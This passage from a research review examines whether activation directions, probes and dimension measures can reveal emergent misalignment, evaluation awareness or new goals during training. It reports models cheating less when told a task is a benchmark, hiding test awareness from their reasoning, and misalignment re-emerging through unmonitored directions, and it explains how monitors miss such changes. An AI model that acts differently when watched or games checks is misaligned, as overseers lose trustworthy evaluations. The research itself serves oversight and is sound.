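The strongest of the ten directions was one the researchers call the "toxic persona", because it is most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. The directions produce different kinds of bad behaviour, so the change in character involves more than one direction. The count of ten depends on how the researchers chose which directions to keep, so it does not measure the dimension of the change.

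The toxic persona direction could give an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, activity along this direction rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples when the examples were health advice, and at 75% when they were code. The experiment compared separate models rather than successive checkpoints of one, so it doesn't show how much warning a developer would get during training. The researchers had also identified the direction using models that were already misaligned.

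Directions like this can mislead if they capture the wrong difference. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds a direction by subtracting the average activity for 50 aligned responses from the average for 50 misaligned ones, and warns that this direction may also encode the responses' content or style. Subtracting two averages gives a single direction, however complicated the real difference is.

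Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reduced this problem by keeping the responses identical. Nadaf ran each response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. For each of four subjects, such as medicine and code, Nadaf summarized the differences in the model's activity with four directions out of 5,120. The four sets of directions overlapped far more than random sets would, even before the model had any harmful fine-tuning.

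Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the model's activity, or added them to it, and did the same with random directions for comparison:

| Intervention | Effect of persona directions on misaligned answers | Effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | Almost none (27.5%) |
| Remove after fine-tuning | Fell by about a third | None |
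| Add to the original model | Rose from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | None |

The results all come from one model, but they are good evidence that a few directions can produce a broad change of character. They are weaker evidence that the whole change lies along those directions, because removing them from the finished model left about two thirds of the misaligned answers. Removing them during training prevented wider misbehaviour, but this is less surprising than it seems, because it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice.

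Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can cause misalignment through different directions when the known ones are suppressed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized activity along selected directions, but misalignment could return during longer training through other directions in the same layer. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. A developer who monitored only the original direction might mistake more harmful training for safer training.

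The effect also depends on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code by adjusting all its weights, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. With LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, the figure was 3.4%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon as a whole. It reports that misalignment was sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs.

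A change of character is also different from a new goal. These experiments mostly measured whether a model gave malicious or harmful answers to questions, which a model can do without consistently pursuing any objective. An agent can also pursue an unintended objective, such as reaching the corner of a maze, with no change in how it talks.

### A few directions within high-dimensional activity

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the dimension of a set of characters and how much of a model's total activity the set accounts for. They prompted three language models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a poet or a ghost, and averaged the activity for each role over many responses. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between these averages. The leading component ranged from fantastical characters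 to roles that resemble the models' usual helpful assistant.

In ordinary conversations, however, the components of this persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activity. The rest probably reflected the content and grammar of the responses. Averaging over many responses had removed most of that variation, which partly explains why the role averages had such a low dimension.

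Lu and colleagues limited how far a model's activity could move from the assistant end of the main axis, which is a single direction. Harmful responses to prompts asking the model to play a harmful character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four ability tests. A few directions can therefore control a model's character even when its activity varies along many others.

### Measuring dimension while a goal forms

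No published study seems to have tracked the dimension of an agent's activity while it acquired a goal, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers have examined both goals and dimension during training, but apparently not in the same agents.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examined how agents represented their goals at several checkpoints. When the researchers moved an agent closer to its goal, it headed for the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even if a shorter path led straight to the goal. When they gave a patch of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agent detoured into it. This is causal evidence that a representation guided where the agent went, but it concerns the similarity between representations rather than their dimension.

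*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) tracked effective rank in agents that learned from recorded experience. The rank collapsed as the agents learned basic behaviours, then rose, then collapsed again. The study compared rank with the agents' performance but not with their goals, and found that the relationship between rank and performance was unreliable. For example, changing the activation function or the optimizer could raise the rank without improving performance.

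Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse experiments would allow a more direct test. In the world with cheese in the corner, training with 10% distinguishing levels produces a mouse that seeks the cheese, while training with 0.1% produces one that seeks the corner. Researchers could train many mice of each kind, run their checkpoints on the same levels and see whether dimension distinguishes the two groups before behaviour does.

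## Evidence from probes for knowledge of being tested

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness more thoroughly than other kinds of situational knowledge. It is convenient to study because they can compare a model's activity on prompts from benchmarks with its activity on prompts from real users. This makes it a good case for studying how situational knowledge appears in a model's activity and how that changes during training.

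The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to read what a model writes. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. For example, the news report says recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when instructed to.

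A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled its reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in evaluations, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the cause, so researchers also look for it in the model's internal activity.

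### How a probe direction works

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the prompts through the model and record one layer's activity at the last token of each.
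2. In each pair, subtract the activity for the evaluation prompt from the activity for the deployment prompt.
3. Average the 16 differences and rescale the result to length 1. This is the probe direction.
4. To score a new prompt, use the direction's entries as a linear readout's weights and take the weighted sum.

If a layer had two units and the average difference were (3, 4), the direction would be (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activity (5, 5) would score 7 and one with activity (2, 1) would score 2, so the first would look more like deployment.

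AUROC measures how well the scores separate two sets of prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deployment prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen evaluation prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Scores with an AUROC of 0.3 separate the sets as well as scores with an AUROC of 0.7, but in the opposite direction.

Researchers check whether the model uses this information by steering it, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it processes a prompt or writes an answer. If steering towards the evaluation side makes the model write about tests more often, the direction can influence its output.

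### What models represent and what they write

Heidari and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and Nemotron families. They scored 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. Not all layers did well, and some in the Olmo models fell below 0.5.

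The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model, GPT-5.4, graded how strongly each answer showed evaluation awareness, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). Every model scored 0 on at least 93.9% of its answers.

The researchers then checked whether the model was more likely to mention a test on prompts that the probe scored as more like evaluations. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the grades was below 0.19 in every layer of every model. In four of the six models, even the highest correlation was no better than random directions could produce.

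This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the correlation cannot get very high when nearly all the grades are 0. If a share p of the answers get a grade above 0, and we ignore differences among those grades, the highest possible rank correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). A perfect probe would have scored only 0.41 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, where p is 6.1%, and 0.07 for Nemotron, where p is 0.17%. All of these prompts also came from an evaluation, so the probe had to rank tests against one another, which is harder than telling them from ordinary conversations.

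The grades also depend heavily on the instructions to the grader. When Heidari and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a score from 0 to 100 with less guidance, it scored 57% to 67% of the fine-tuned Olmo models' answers above 0, compared with 3% to 6% under the original instructions. In most of the extra cases, the model reasoned about the role it had to play but didn't mention a test. The original, stricter grades are therefore more credible, though no one checked them against human judgements.

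Steering had a clearer effect. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average grade by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and strong steering sometimes produced empty answers. Steering the other way made little difference, since the grades were already close to 0.

These pushes were large, since at full strength the added vector was as long as the layer's average activity. Heidari and colleagues do not report any tests that steered with random directions, a control that Nadaf's persona experiments included, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model. The direction also comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so strengthening it may just make the model more likely to write about evaluators.

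Steering changed what the models wrote about tests, but the experiment did not measure whether they behaved better or worse. There is some evidence that recent models behave differently when told they are being tested. In a small, tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

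Anthropic also looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator reviews each audit transcript using interpretability tools, and a judge then scores it. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

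### Model size and the best layer

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. They built probe directions from 203 pairs of questions and tested them on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from deployment. Across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer's AUROC was further from 0.5 in larger models.

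There are several reasons to doubt that this is a general law. Most model families contributed only one or two sizes. The researchers left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because of earlier reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so their best layer's score is more likely to be high by luck.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares more model sizes within each family on the same data. The table shows the best layer's AUROC, its position in the network (from 0 at the input to 1 at the output), and how often the model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation.

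| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
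| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |

As model size increases, AUROC both rises and falls in Qwen and only falls in Gemma, so neither family follows the power law. The highest value, 0.873, came from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. As with stated awareness, a good probe score did not guarantee good answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best AUROC in its family but answered slightly less accurately than chance when asked.

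In both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer for probing was close to the output in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the difference between evaluation and deployment more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is already available in early layers.

The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than knowledge of being tested. The model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.021 is the first layer. As Manek describes the method, the probe reads the activity entering a layer, and the first layer receives a stored vector for each token, before the model has combined information from different tokens. A prompt's average score then depends only on which tokens it contains and how often.

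The direction has the same limitation. Manek calculates it from the token that answers each paired question, such as A or B, so at this depth it could encode only a difference between answer letters. If the layers are numbered as the paper states, a direction with no information about testing separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.754.

### Test status or prompt style

Benchmark prompts differ from real conversations in topic, length and wording, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything about testing. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is unlikely to explain their results, because the two prompts in each of their 16 pairs match in style, length and topic.

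Matched pairs make the direction cleaner, but the MASK and WildChat prompts used to test it were not matched. A direction that encodes the difference between "real user" and "AI evaluator" can also line up with a difference in style. MASK, for example, often asks the model to play a role, such as a company spokesperson, and a probe might respond to that. The failure of random directions doesn't show that the successful direction detects tests rather than a difference like this.

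Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt and, for Nemotron, could set a threshold that separated ordinary conversations from two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions. On a third benchmark, MASK, the same threshold did worse than chance in the middle and late layers because the scores were reversed. A direction that encoded test status consistently would place all three benchmarks on the same side of the threshold.

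Changing a prompt's format can also change the result, even when the content stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which are the markers that show a model where each message starts and ends. The developer's own template gave a much higher AUROC than the other two. Heidari and colleagues also cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can confound probes. They cite Nayan and colleagues as well, who found across 37 models that the ability to label evaluations largely followed the benchmark's format.

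Manek did find evidence against a different explanation, that the models had memorized the test prompts. The models did poorly at completing the prompts when given the first 60%, and predicted them less well than similar prompts from the same dataset. But a model can respond to the style of a benchmark without having seen its questions.

A stronger test would vary style and test status independently. Researchers could write casual and formal prompts, include both tests and real requests in each style, build a direction that separates tests from real requests using the casual prompts, and apply it to the formal ones. If the direction still separated the two, this cross-condition generalization would show that the model encodes test status in much the same way in both styles. Heidari and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues, and Manek did not run this test, so their results show only that models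 separate these particular collections of prompts.

### Evaluation awareness during Olmo 3's training

Heidari and colleagues repeated their experiments on the publicly released checkpoints of Olmo 3, testing the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The base models already separated evaluation from deployment prompts. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

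The probe direction also changed most during supervised fine-tuning. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The cosine between any two of the three later stages' directions was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees.

This stability may not be specific to evaluation awareness. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so if the last two stages changed those weights only slightly, most directions would have stayed nearly the same. Comparing these cosines with those for an unrelated property, such as whether a prompt is polite, would show whether the evaluation-awareness direction is unusually stable, but Heidari and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

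The share of answers with a grade above 0 changed as follows:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After direct preference optimization | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The paper's abstract states that steering had a larger effect at each successive stage, but the detailed results show this only for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model responded most strongly as a base model. Its response weakened after supervised fine-tuning, hardly changed after preference optimization and partly recovered after reinforcement learning. At every stage, it responded less than the smaller model.

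*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) measured stated awareness at many more checkpoints. The researchers gave each checkpoint 444 harmful or adversarial requests, collected eight answers to each, and used a language model to find reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Even at the last pretraining checkpoint they tested, only about 1.2% of written reasoning did so. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, preference optimization cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average over that stage.

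The training data explain the first increase. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared the example answers to 6,735 safety prompts from two training stages. In the supervised fine-tuning data, 21% of the answers mentioned a possible test. The fall during preference optimization is harder to explain. In that stage's data, 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is less than 21%. But a reader of their post pointed out that this kind of training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so the data should have pushed the rate up.

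They also looked for changes in behaviour. Because prompts that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway, they compared the model's answers to the same question with and without a mention of testing. The difference in refusal rates varied widely between checkpoints. Reinforcement learning seemed to increase the difference overall, while supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect.

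Together, the two studies suggest that what a model writes about tests can change a great deal while the probe direction hardly moves. However, they used different prompts, and Heidari and colleagues found no such sharp fall during preference optimization. Even if the direction stays fixed, training could move a model's activity further along it or make later layers respond to it more strongly.

### A stable direction and a changing dimension

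Li and colleagues' measurements of Tülu 3.1 make a useful comparison, because its effective rank kept changing during the two stages that left Olmo 3's evaluation direction almost fixed:

| Change between checkpoints | Effective rank in Tülu 3.1 | Evaluation direction in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| During preference optimization | Rose | Almost unchanged |
| During reinforcement learning | Fell | Almost unchanged |

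If both patterns occurred in the same model, its effective rank would be changing for reasons unrelated to how it encodes test status. For example, suppose a layer has 100 directions with equal variance, one of which encodes test status. If training removes all the variance from 50 of the others, effective rank falls from 100 to 50, but the direction that encodes test status does not change.

The comparison is only suggestive because the models had different pretraining, fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning. Effective rank might have barely changed in Olmo 3, or the evaluation direction might have rotated in Tülu. The measurements also differ, since Li and colleagues calculated effective rank from the last layer's activity, while Heidari and colleagues compared directions at the layer where the probe worked best, using only 16 pairs of prompts.

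Researchers could settle this by making both measurements on the same checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning is the most promising stage to study because the evaluation direction changed most then. The finished checkpoints of Olmo 3 are public, and cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides checkpoints saved every 25 steps from a replication of the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning. With these, researchers could see whether effective rank changes when the direction rotates, when the model starts to mention tests, or at an unrelated time.

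## Whether dimension could reveal a new goal or new situational knowledge

A developer who plots a layer's dimension at every checkpoint might hope to see the curve bend when the model acquires a new goal or learns to recognize tests. We can calculate how large the bend would be in a simple case, where the model starts to encode one new variable and the rest of its activity stays the same.

### One new direction among a hundred

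Suppose that a layer's activity varies equally along D perpendicular directions, and training adds one more, which takes up a share e of the total variance. Each old direction then has a share of (1 − e)/D. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it becomes

participation ratio = 1 / ((1 − e)²/D + e²)

With 100 original directions, the participation ratio and the effective rank both start at 100 and change as follows:

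| Share of variance in the new direction | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.2 | 100.3 |
| 1% | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 2.3% | 99.3 | 100.4 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 87.3 |

A weak new direction raises the participation ratio because the activity now varies in one more way. A strong one lowers it because the variance is less evenly spread. The two effects cancel when the ratio is still D, which means that

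(1 − e)² + D·e² = 1

Expanding the square and dividing by e gives the crossover, e = 2/(D + 1). With 100 directions, this is about 2% of the variance. The crossover for effective rank is about 2.7%, so a new direction with a share between the two raises effective rank but lowers the participation ratio. A developer who knew that the model had gained exactly one variable would still need to know how strongly the model encodes it to predict whether the curve would go up or down.

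Adding one direction can raise the participation ratio by at most 1, even if the original directions have unequal shares of the variance, because the formula uses only the sum of their squared shares. The rise is largest when the new direction's share, e, is 1/(D + 1), where D is the ratio before the addition. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, a true rise from 100 to 101 would be measured as a rise from 66.7 to 67.1 with 200 prompts in a very wide layer. Li and colleagues saw effective rank double or triple during pretraining, so a change this small would be easy to miss.

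A fall from 100 to 55 would be obvious, but it would not show that anything new had appeared. If one of the original hundred directions grew to 10% of the variance, the ratio would fall to 55.0, almost the same value as for a new direction. This could happen if the model started to distinguish code from prose more strongly.

The calculation assumes that the other directions stay the same. But a new goal might reorganize the whole layer, for instance if the model replaced separate habits for many situations with one general aim, and dimension could then change much more. This is plausible because dimension fell in the grokking experiments when networks replaced memorized answers with a rule. However, models with different goals can learn the same general rule, so a large change would be stronger evidence that the model had generalized than that it had a new goal.

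### Prompts that do not involve the goal

Dimension also depends on which prompts the developer uses. A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests may process a recipe exactly as it did before.

Suppose that prompts involving a new variable shift the activity by a fixed amount a along the variable's direction, and that other prompts cause no shift along it. If a fraction q of the prompts involve the variable, the variance along that direction is q(1 − q)a². If the variable accounts for 10% of the total variance when half of the prompts involve it, it accounts for only 0.44% when 1% of them do. In the example with 100 directions, the participation ratio would then rise to 100.7 instead of falling to 55, although the model encodes the variable equally strongly in both cases.

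Ordinary text can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, however. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers ran unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activity on the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the activity of a model trained on financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models.

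However, this trace is an average, and the calculation of dimension starts by subtracting the average. If every prompt shifts the activity by the same amount, q is 1 and the variance q(1 − q)a² is zero. Such shifts can be a large part of what training changes. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared activity on harmful requests before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the change when the average shift was included, but 78 were needed to account for 95% of what remained after subtracting it. A developer can detect an average shift by comparing two checkpoints directly, but a curve of participation ratio or effective rank leaves it out.

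The traces also mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and the researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. A goal acquired during broad training might therefore leave little trace on unrelated text.

### Variance and influence on behaviour

A direction with little variance can still control what a network does. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to output two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer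 and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one.

To check that the weak direction affected the network's answers, the researchers steered the network along it. This reversed its answers about the hard feature without changing its answers about the easy one, and took a much smaller push than reversing the easy answers did.

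The variance of the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. A change in dimension while the network was learning the hard feature could therefore mostly reflect the easy one it had already learned.

Features that the networks learned later, or that were present in 10% of the examples instead of 50%, also tended to get less variance. A goal that a model picks up from a few fine-tuning examples could meet both conditions. The pattern has exceptions. With some combinations of training methods, the hard feature got slightly more variance than the easy one, and some image networks encoded shape more strongly than colour although shape was harder to learn.

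Language models show a similar mismatch between variance and importance. In the experiments on science questions, they answered just as well without their 50 leading directions. Nakamura ranked the directions along which assistant training had changed Llama's activity and removed them one at a time. Without the first, the model refused 84% of harmful requests, down from 97%. Without the second, it refused 99%, so the direction with the second-largest share of the change had no visible role in refusal.

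To address this problem, researchers could use effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions than the participation ratio does, or go further and rescale every direction to the same variance. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance creates a new bias, because many directions are only noise. Their small network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. They accept that variance still reveals part of what a network does, since the easy feature did drive half of the answers. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter as much.

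### Other reasons for dimension to change

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models with different settings to find out what determines effective rank. They focused on the output matrix, the weights that convert the last layer's activity into a score for each token. Its effective rank rose with the amount of text per update, the total amount of training text, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Models of the same size with almost the same loss could have effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

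Multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by as much as 100 had little effect on this rank. The rank depended more on how far the learning rate declined by the end of training. When the learning rate stopped at a tenth of its peak instead of falling almost to zero, the rank stayed higher and the loss was worse.

These results are a smaller problem for monitoring than they seem. The effective rank of the last layer's activity varied much less between models than that of the output matrix. Many of the settings also stay fixed within a single training run, so they cannot explain why a measure's trend changes partway through the run. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training settings, and successive checkpoints from one run nearly meet that condition.

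However, developers usually change the learning rate during a run and the mixture of data between stages. Li and colleagues used a toy model to show that effective rank can also fall, rise and fall again because some tokens are much more common than others and the layer is narrower than the vocabulary.

The format of the prompts can affect the measured dimension more than the training does. When Nakamura gave the assistant version of Llama its usual chat markers and the base version plain text, it seemed to take about 46 directions to describe the difference between them. When both versions had the same markers, it took 12. A developer who switched to a chat format when fine-tuning began could mistake the effect of the new format for a change in the model.

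The best remedy for these problems is a control run with the same settings and schedule but without the data that might teach the goal. Developers can afford this for a short fine-tuning run, but it would roughly double the cost of pretraining a large model, so in that case they would have to rely on smaller models.

### Different goals with the same dimension

Two CoinRun agents could have identical hidden activity but different goals. In both, one direction in the last hidden layer would encode which way the coin is, and another would encode which way the end of the level is. The first agent's output weights would use the direction for the coin, and the second's would use the direction for the end. The agents would behave identically on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. No measure of their hidden activity, such as its dimension or a probe's accuracy, could distinguish them.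 Only examining the output weights or testing the agents on a level with the coin somewhere else would reveal the difference.

Real agents with different goals would probably differ somewhere in their activity, but their representations could still have the same dimension, because dimension does not depend on which variable each direction encodes.

The same limitation affects measures of weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the training with the two answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, so that the data taught no consistent preference. The participation ratio of the change in weights was 29.5% of its maximum with the real preferences and 30.4% with the scrambled ones, compared with 75.4% for a random matrix. The measure could therefore distinguish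 a trained update from a random matrix, but it could not show whether the training data contained a consistent preference. Comparing the directions of the weight changes did distinguish the two kinds of training.

Dimension might still differ between goals that require different amounts of information. An agent that seeks the coin anywhere has to track the coin's position, while one that always moves right can ignore it. But the second agent still sees the coin on every level, and training doesn't necessarily remove information the agent doesn't use. The argument also doesn't apply to goals that require the same amount of information, such as seeking a red cross and seeking a blue one.

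A signal can also be useful if it prompts further investigation, even without showing what has changed. Chou and colleagues similarly defend their geometric markers by comparing them to cholesterol tests. For dimension to serve this purpose, it would have to change more often when a model's goal changes than when the goal stays the same, and nobody has shown that it does.

### A monitor with named directions

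In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how much it helps to choose directions for their meaning. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from the difference in activity under contrasting instructions. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activity had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements.

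They fitted this monitor to runs on four data sets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with alternatives that used other information:

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Movement along the seven alignment traits | 1.8% |
| Movement along seven principal components | 18.0% |
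| Distance moved, in any direction | 24.0% |
| Movement along seven unrelated traits, such as humour | 36.9% |
| Movement along seven random directions | 43.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% |

None of the alternatives measures dimension, but distance moved is like dimension in that it contains no information about content. Distance moved did better than the training loss and much worse than the alignment traits.

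The movement was low-dimensional, with one axis accounting for 78.6% of its variance across models and data sets. This would have been a poor warning sign, because in two of the four models, harmless mathematics examples and bad medical advice moved the activity along almost the same line, differing only in distance. Distance was also unreliable, since harmless advice about extreme sports moved Llama's activity 72% as far as dangerous advice did, yet the models trained on harmless advice gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time.

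The monitor's main weakness is that it needs examples of training that has already gone wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without refitting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After refitting, it missed 16.4% of them. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. It predicts misaligned answers, which a model can give without pursuing any lasting goal.

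### What a targeted test would need

The evidence so far suggests a test for a particular goal. The design proposed below combines methods from different experiments and is not an established method.

A goal is harder to read from activity than a fact about the prompt, because it may be the same for every prompt. A mouse that always seeks cheese never provides a contrasting case in which it does not. Researchers can instead look for the variables that the goal refers to. In the world where the cheese is usually in the corner, the relevant variables are the first step of the shortest route to the cheese and the first step of the shortest route to the corner. The test could work as follows:

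1. Build mazes in which each of these steps can be horizontal or vertical, in all four combinations, and vary the wall layout, colours and distances. In ordinary training levels the two steps nearly always agree, so a readout for one would pass as a readout for the other.
2. Choose the layer and the moment to measure in advance, and run the same mazes through every checkpoint.
3. At each checkpoint, train a readout for each variable on some layouts and test it on others. Calculate the parallelism of each variable as well.
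4. Do the same for a control variable that neither goal depends on, and repeat everything in matched training runs that should not produce the suspected goal.
5. Push the activity along the direction for the cheese, then along the direction for the corner, and see whether the mouse changes course. Compare the results with equally large pushes in random directions.
6. Let the mouse run freely in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and record where it goes.

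The third step needs both measures because transfer can improve for two reasons. Yang and colleagues derive an approximation for the error of a readout in a new context, assuming that its threshold is adjusted to that context:

error ≈ Φ(−k × parallelism)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and k is half the distance between the two groups of points in the new context, divided by the noise along the readout's direction. With k at 2, raising parallelism from 0.5 to 1 cuts the error from 16% to 2%. But the error also falls, from 31% to 16%, if parallelism stays at 0.5 and k rises from 1 to 2, which makes the variable clearer but no more abstract.

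The control variable accounts for changes that affect everything. If transfer accuracy rose from 60% to 80% for the cheese and from 60% to 75% for the control, only 5 of the 20 points would be specific to the cheese. Nakamura needed a similar subtraction to find the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In Llama, the leading direction of change on harmful requests had a cosine of only 0.34 with the known refusal direction, even with matched formats. Subtracting the average change on harmless requests raised the cosine to 0.77.

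Steering could distinguish the two CoinRun agents with identical activity, because pushing along the coin direction would change the behaviour only of the agent that uses it. But a successful push shows only that a direction can affect behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push may overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the chosen direction seem like the only cause.

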